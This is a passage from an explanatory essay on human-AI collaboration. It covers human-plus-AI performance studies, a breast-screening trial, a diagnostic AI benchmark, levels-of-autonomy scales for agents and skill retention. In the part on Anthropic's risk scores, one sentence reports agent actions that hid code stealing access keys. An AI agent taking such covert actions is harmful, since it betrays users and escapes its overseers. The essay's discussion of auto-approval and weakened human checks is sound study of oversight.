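Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, combinations were most promising when people outperformed the AI on their own and when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but often fell short on tasks that involved making decisions. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, notes that when the AI was better than the person, giving the person the final decision made results worse. In one such task, detecting fake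 reviews, the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate.

A likely reason is that to use advice well, people need to know when it is wrong. Someone better than the AI at a task can often tell, but someone worse will overrule good advice about as readily as bad. Creative work may suffer less because a person can keep the useful parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, whereas they have to accept or reject advice on a yes-or-no decision as a whole.

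The test is demanding. If a person scores 70 per cent alone, the AI 80 and the two together 77, the combination fails even though the AI has helped the person considerably. Choosing the better of two measured scores also slightly favours working alone, because the higher score is likely to be higher partly by chance. If the person and the AI are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will overstate their true performance by about 1.1 points on average. Neither objection matters to an organisation that could have used the AI alone. AI has also improved a great deal since June 2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks.

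### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why advice can do harm. In their model, a doctor and an AI estimate the same quantity from partly overlapping sets of findings. The doctor knows how reliable the AI is but treats its estimate as independent, and so counts the shared findings twice, a mistake psychologists call correlation neglect.

Suppose the doctor has 12 findings, all equally informative, and two-thirds of the AI's findings are among them. Both also start with background knowledge worth another 12 findings. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate, so lower numbers are better.

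| AI's findings | Shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Doctor who uses the AI's estimate perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse, because the doctor counts two shared findings twice, which does more harm than the AI's one new finding does good. An AI as good as the doctor helps. In the last row, the AI alone beats the doctor with advice, even though the doctor still has two findings that the AI lacks. A doctor who understood the overlap could use those two findings to do better than the AI.

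The general formula for the doctor who double-counts is

expected error = 1/T + 2λa/T²,

where a is the strength of the AI's evidence, λ is the share of it that the doctor already has, and T is the combined strength of the background knowledge, the doctor's evidence and the AI's. The table measures strength in units of 12 findings, so an AI with 15 findings has a = 1.25. The second term is the penalty for overlap and disappears if nothing is shared.

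If less than half of the AI's evidence is shared, even a weak AI improves the doctor's estimate. If more than half is shared, the AI must reach a minimum strength to help, which is 8 findings in the example. Above an upper threshold of about 13 findings, the AI does better alone. The two thresholds move closer together as the overlap grows. In the example, they meet when three-quarters of the AI's evidence is shared, and beyond that the doctor should never work with the AI's advice.

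Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, unless people get better at using it. This holds only if the AI can keep gathering evidence. If only a quarter of its findings are shared, the AI needs about 31 findings before it does better alone than a doctor with its advice. If it can get only 24, because the rest come from examining the patient in person, the doctor with advice remains the best choice, however well the AI uses them.

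The paper contains no data of its own, although it cites an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. Real doctors may also distrust an AI or learn over time which findings it has already used. Still, designers can try applying the model by training an AI to predict what doctors tend to miss, or by showing which parts of its advice rest on evidence the doctor hasn't seen.

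### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which ones need the second reader. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists instead of one (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

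*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI or to the usual two readers without it. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

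| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first row runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, though AusDoc's headline presents the result as a 12 per cent cut. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did. The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031).

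Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and increased detected cancers by 29 per cent. A 44 per cent reduction in reading would be expected if about 12 per cent of examinations still had two readers.

The two groups were almost equal in size, so the percentages correspond to roughly 340 cancers found by screening with the AI and 260 without it. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 80 or so extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them earlier may have helped some of these women, but others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely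 to be harmless.

MASAI is good evidence that a hospital can give some cases more human attention than others without missing more cancers. It did not test learned deferral, because a radiologist read every image and the AI sorted them by risk without estimating whether it or the radiologist was more likely to be right. Sorting by risk makes sense because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless second look. If one group of women has a 5 per cent chance of cancer and another has 0.1 per cent, a second reading is fifty times as likely to catch a missed cancer in the first group, provided radiologists miss the same share in both.

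The radiologists could also see what the AI had marked, so the trial combined this sorting with advice. The marks may explain most of the extra cancers detected, and the sorting most of the time saved, but only a trial with a third group, whose radiologists didn't see the marks, could confirm that. No group had the AI reading alone, so the trial can't show complementarity.

### Doctors and an AI tested separately

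Other research has measured AI and doctors working alone. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside a paper in *Science*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, in which a person or AI works through a case as a doctor would, asking questions and ordering tests step by step before settling on a diagnosis.

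EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The physicians worked individually, although a hospital would probably call in specialists for cases as hard as the journal's.

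Deferring a random tenth of the complex cases from the AI to these physicians would lower accuracy from 83 per cent to about 78. Deferral would help only if the model could pick out cases on which the physician was more likely to be right, and no one can tell from the overall scores whether any exist. If the physicians solved only cases that the AI also solved, even perfect deferral would leave accuracy at 83 per cent. Perfect deferral could raise it to 100 if they solved every case the AI got wrong, or to 89 if their mistakes were independent of the AI's.

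The scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of advice, since nobody in the comparison saw anyone else's answer. A physician who always accepted the AI's diagnosis would score 83 per cent, and one who ignored it would score 36 per cent. The meta-analysis suggests that most physicians would score somewhere in between, because the AI is much more accurate than they are.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, who will again work separately from the AI. If the researchers publish both assessments for each patient, others could still count how often the physician was right when the AI was wrong, and so work out how much a deferral rule could gain.

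## 2023 to 2026: levels of autonomy for AI agents

Unlike a diagnostic model, which only gives an answer, an AI agent can also act, because its developers have connected it to tools for running code, searching the web, sending messages and so on. The division of work between user and agent is often a setting. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and repairing software, asks the user to approve each action. But as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains, users can turn on auto-approval and let it work alone.

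A carmaker decides in advance which level of driving automation a feature is for, whereas a programmer can have the same agent suggest a single line of code for one task and rewrite half a program for the next. This flexibility is a large part of why researchers went back to levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

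### Three scales and one bug

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers sales tax twice. Somebody has to find the cause, choose a fix, write it, test it and release it. Three scales describe how a programmer and an AI agent could share this work.

*Levels of AGI* (Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines six levels of autonomy, named after the AI's role. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington define five levels, named after the user's role. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much a task needs a person, from H1 (least) to H5 (most). The matches in the table are approximate.

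| How the bug gets fixed | AI's role (*Levels of AGI*) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Need for a person (Human Agency Scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer does the work and asks the agent to explain code or complete lines | 1 or 2: tool or consultant | 1: operator | H5: continuous |
| They agree on a plan, split the work and can take over from each other | 3: collaborator | 2: collaborator | H3: equal partnership |
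| The agent leads, but has to ask the programmer which tax rule applies | 4: expert | 3: consultant | H4: the agent cannot succeed without human input |
| The agent does everything and asks only before releasing the repair | 4: expert | 4: approver | H2: minimal |
| The agent repairs and releases the program, and the programmer can only read a log or shut it down | 5: agent | 5: observer | H1: none |

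The first two scales use "consultant" in nearly opposite ways. In *Levels of AGI* the consultant is the AI, which helps when asked, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user, and the agent does most of the planning and work. Two engineers who agree to build a "consultant" system could therefore build very different products.

The Human Agency Scale puts the five arrangements in a different order because it ranks them by how much the AI depends on a person, not by how much the person does. If an agent cannot finish a task until a person answers one question about tax, the task is at H4, even if answering takes only a minute. To count as H3, a partnership must also outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find this complementarity on average in the experiments they pooled. The scale has no obvious place for a job that people and AI share equally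 but do worse than the AI would alone.

At level 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the programmer can take over the agent's work at any time. If something goes wrong at level 3, the programmer may only be able to pause the agent and send it comments. Level 4 combines several steps of the older ten-step scale. For example, a level 4 agent that edits files freely but asks before a release is at about level 7 on the older scale for the edits and level 5 for the release.

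The three scales differ less about capability than they first appear to. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes Morris and colleagues' higher levels as ones AI reaches as it becomes more capable. But Anthropic cites the same work as treating autonomy as a choice separate from capability. The two readings are compatible if capability makes a higher level possible without making it advisable.

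### Doing the work and approving it

A single level of autonomy still does not specify who may decide what. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, by Zheng, Pan and Lan, proposes the 9A framework for research, named after nine concepts that begin with A. It separately records the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to act on the result. For the tax bug, the record might look like this.

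| Activity | Actor | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Agent | The agent decides when it has found it |
| Choosing a repair | Agent, which proposes two | The programmer picks one |
| Writing and testing it | Agent | The agent continues unless the programmer stops it |
| Releasing it | Agent | The shop's release manager approves |

Research systems already mix levels of autonomy. In AutoResearchClaw, for example, AI agents move from stage to stage by themselves, but a researcher decides at certain checkpoints whether the work continues.

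Google divides programming between AI and people in a similar way. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code and human developers then review it. The share was 25 per cent in October 2024. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two figures are compatible because the first measures the share of code written by AI, while the second measures the share of changes in which a person had any part.

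The 88 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much the person did, since a one-line instruction could count the same as a day of rewriting, so it can't show how much AI is speeding up the laboratory's own research. Decrypt's article reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

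Zheng, Pan and Lan add that authority to approve a result is different from influence over it. If the agent shows the programmer two repairs and both hide the double charge without fixing it, the programmer has the final say but no good option. Approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and refuse. Otherwise it is a formality, and the person may take the blame for an outcome they could not control.

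Checking AI's output properly takes time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. Handing over one activity had created more work in the next, as Dekker and Woods would have expected.

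### Whether a level predicts anything

Researchers ran experiments comparing people's performance at several levels of the older scales, but the agent scales are mostly classifications. *Levels of AGI* defines its autonomy levels without testing whether they predict performance. The 9A framework is a basis for designing comparisons. Shao and colleagues collected a great deal of data with their scale, but the data are opinions about tasks, not results from doing them.

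Feng and colleagues come closest to a test, with a procedure they call assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a pass mark, a user gives simple approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the help it needed. Feng and colleagues give no results, and the procedure conflicts with their own definition of autonomy.

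Suppose an agent fixes 70 of 100 bugs alone, 74 with approvals and 86 with advice. It is at level 3 if the pass mark is 80, but at level 5 if the pass mark is 70. The procedure is therefore measuring capability, which the framework was meant to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose a worse agent, built to run without any user involvement, fixes 60 bugs and releases 40 bad repairs. It would not qualify for level 5 at either pass mark, even though it fits the framework's definition of level 5 and is the kind of agent a regulator would most want to identify.

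Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer, but Feng and colleagues object that the code does not show what happens between the agent and its user.

Some researchers already treat an agent's level of autonomy as a guide to its risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues, ranks agents by how little input they take from users and developers, and argues that people give up more control at each higher level. This ranking puts autonomy and human control on a single scale, which Shneiderman's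 two axes were meant to replace.

Anthropic's data suggest that an agent's level of autonomy is not enough to judge risk. The company had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
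| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

These groups come from the extremes, so they do not show how autonomy and risk are related overall. The group with the highest listed risk, which involved hiding code that steals access keys, also had an autonomy score of 8.0, though Anthropic thinks many such actions were security tests. Still, an agent's level of autonomy clearly has to be considered together with what it can act on, since an agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day without much danger. Feng and colleagues allow for this by treating an agent's range of tools as a separate property.

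A direct test would have programmers fix the same bugs at each level of autonomy, count the bad fixes that reach customers, and then remove the agent to see how well the programmers work alone.

### What workers and experts said

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on computers. They also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level on the Human Agency Scale for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did for 47.5 per cent, and less for about a quarter. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the level workers chose most often was H3, equal partnership.

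Shao and colleagues interpret this as workers wanting more agency than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted. A worker who answered H3 may have wanted a partnership or expected the AI to make mistakes if left alone. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately (0.51, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the mismatch is probably noise.

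A separate question, which is better evidence about preferences, asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. For 46.1 per cent of tasks, the average answer was above the middle of the scale, and the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media the figure was only 17.1 per cent. Workers' wishes correlated only weakly (0.17) with what the experts thought AI could do, so a designer who automates whatever is technically possible will often automate tasks people would rather keep.

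The experts placed the work of computer programmers mainly at H1, where AI needs no help, and that of IT project managers mainly at H4. They rated mathematicians' work H5, but AI progress has since made that rating out of date. Shao and colleagues expected such ratings to become outdated and recommended repeating the survey.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Programmers' behaviour is easier to observe than their preferences, because the agent's maker has records of it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next.)

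Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but they probably make far fewer checks. Someone who approves each action in a ten-action turn makes ten decisions, while someone on auto-approval makes none and, at the average rate for experienced users, would interrupt about one turn in eleven. The analysis did not count mistakes that got through, so it is unknown whether those few interruptions catch the mistakes that matter. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

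Within Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The product was also improving during those months, so this is not evidence that fewer interventions caused the higher success rate.

People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which resembles deferral. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops) and less often to get approval (11 per cent). Anthropic concedes that Claude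 may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require people to approve every action. The risk that people will approve actions as a formality supports this conclusion. But Anthropic sells a product that an approval requirement would slow down, and its data do not compare the harm done under the two kinds of oversight.

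Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, even though experts had rated most programming tasks as needing no human help. People made only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The analysis left out sessions that ran without a person, which are a substantial share of use, so people's overall share of the decisions is probably smaller.

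This split varied with the user's expertise. An instruction from someone Claude rated an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went well.

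### Skill as a result of the allocation

If expertise does make people better at directing agents, it matters where the next experts will come from. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) propose making human skill an explicit design goal. They argue that when designers divide work between people and machines, they should count the skill people keep or develop as one of the results, alongside how well the job gets done today. They call this developmental function allocation.

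Trifonov and Levit would identify in advance the step people learn from, and have the AI hold back its answer until the person has tried. For the tax bug, the programmer might have to suggest a cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis. The agent would then challenge the suggestion and help where needed. Later, the programmer would diagnose a similar bug without the agent, to check whether they had the skill. Trifonov and Levit don't want to withhold help from everyone, because writing out routine code may be essential practice for a beginner but a distraction for an expert.

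The experiments they cite give the idea mixed but real support:

- In four experiments with 3,562 people, AI improved professional work while people were using it, but the gains did not consistently last when they worked alone afterwards.
- In a field experiment in mathematics, unrestricted AI improved students' results while they had it and worsened their short-term results without it. A tutor with safeguards largely avoided the loss.
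- Developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at debugging, on average.
- A carefully designed AI tutor produced large learning gains in university physics.

Most of this evidence concerns people who are still learning. Trifonov and Levit distinguish between failing to gain a skill and losing one, and note that unchanged performance without AI is not evidence of decline. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about junior programmers than about whether senior ones will forget how to debug.

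It is also unclear which skills are worth protecting. In Anthropic's sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Knowing how sales tax should work may already matter more for directing an agent than knowing how to program. But if the agent cannot fix its own mistake, the shop will need someone who can read the code.

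A designer could include this in the choice of allocation by comparing the time practice takes with the time it saves. Suppose a team handles 400 bugs a year and has programmers diagnose one in ten themselves first, which takes an extra 20 minutes each time, or about 13 hours a year. If the agent causes one failure a year that it cannot fix, and practised programmers resolve it in 5 hours instead of 20, the practice saves 15 hours, slightly more than it takes. If such a failure happens only every second year, the practice saves less time than it takes, and is worthwhile only if the team also counts the sales lost while the program is down.
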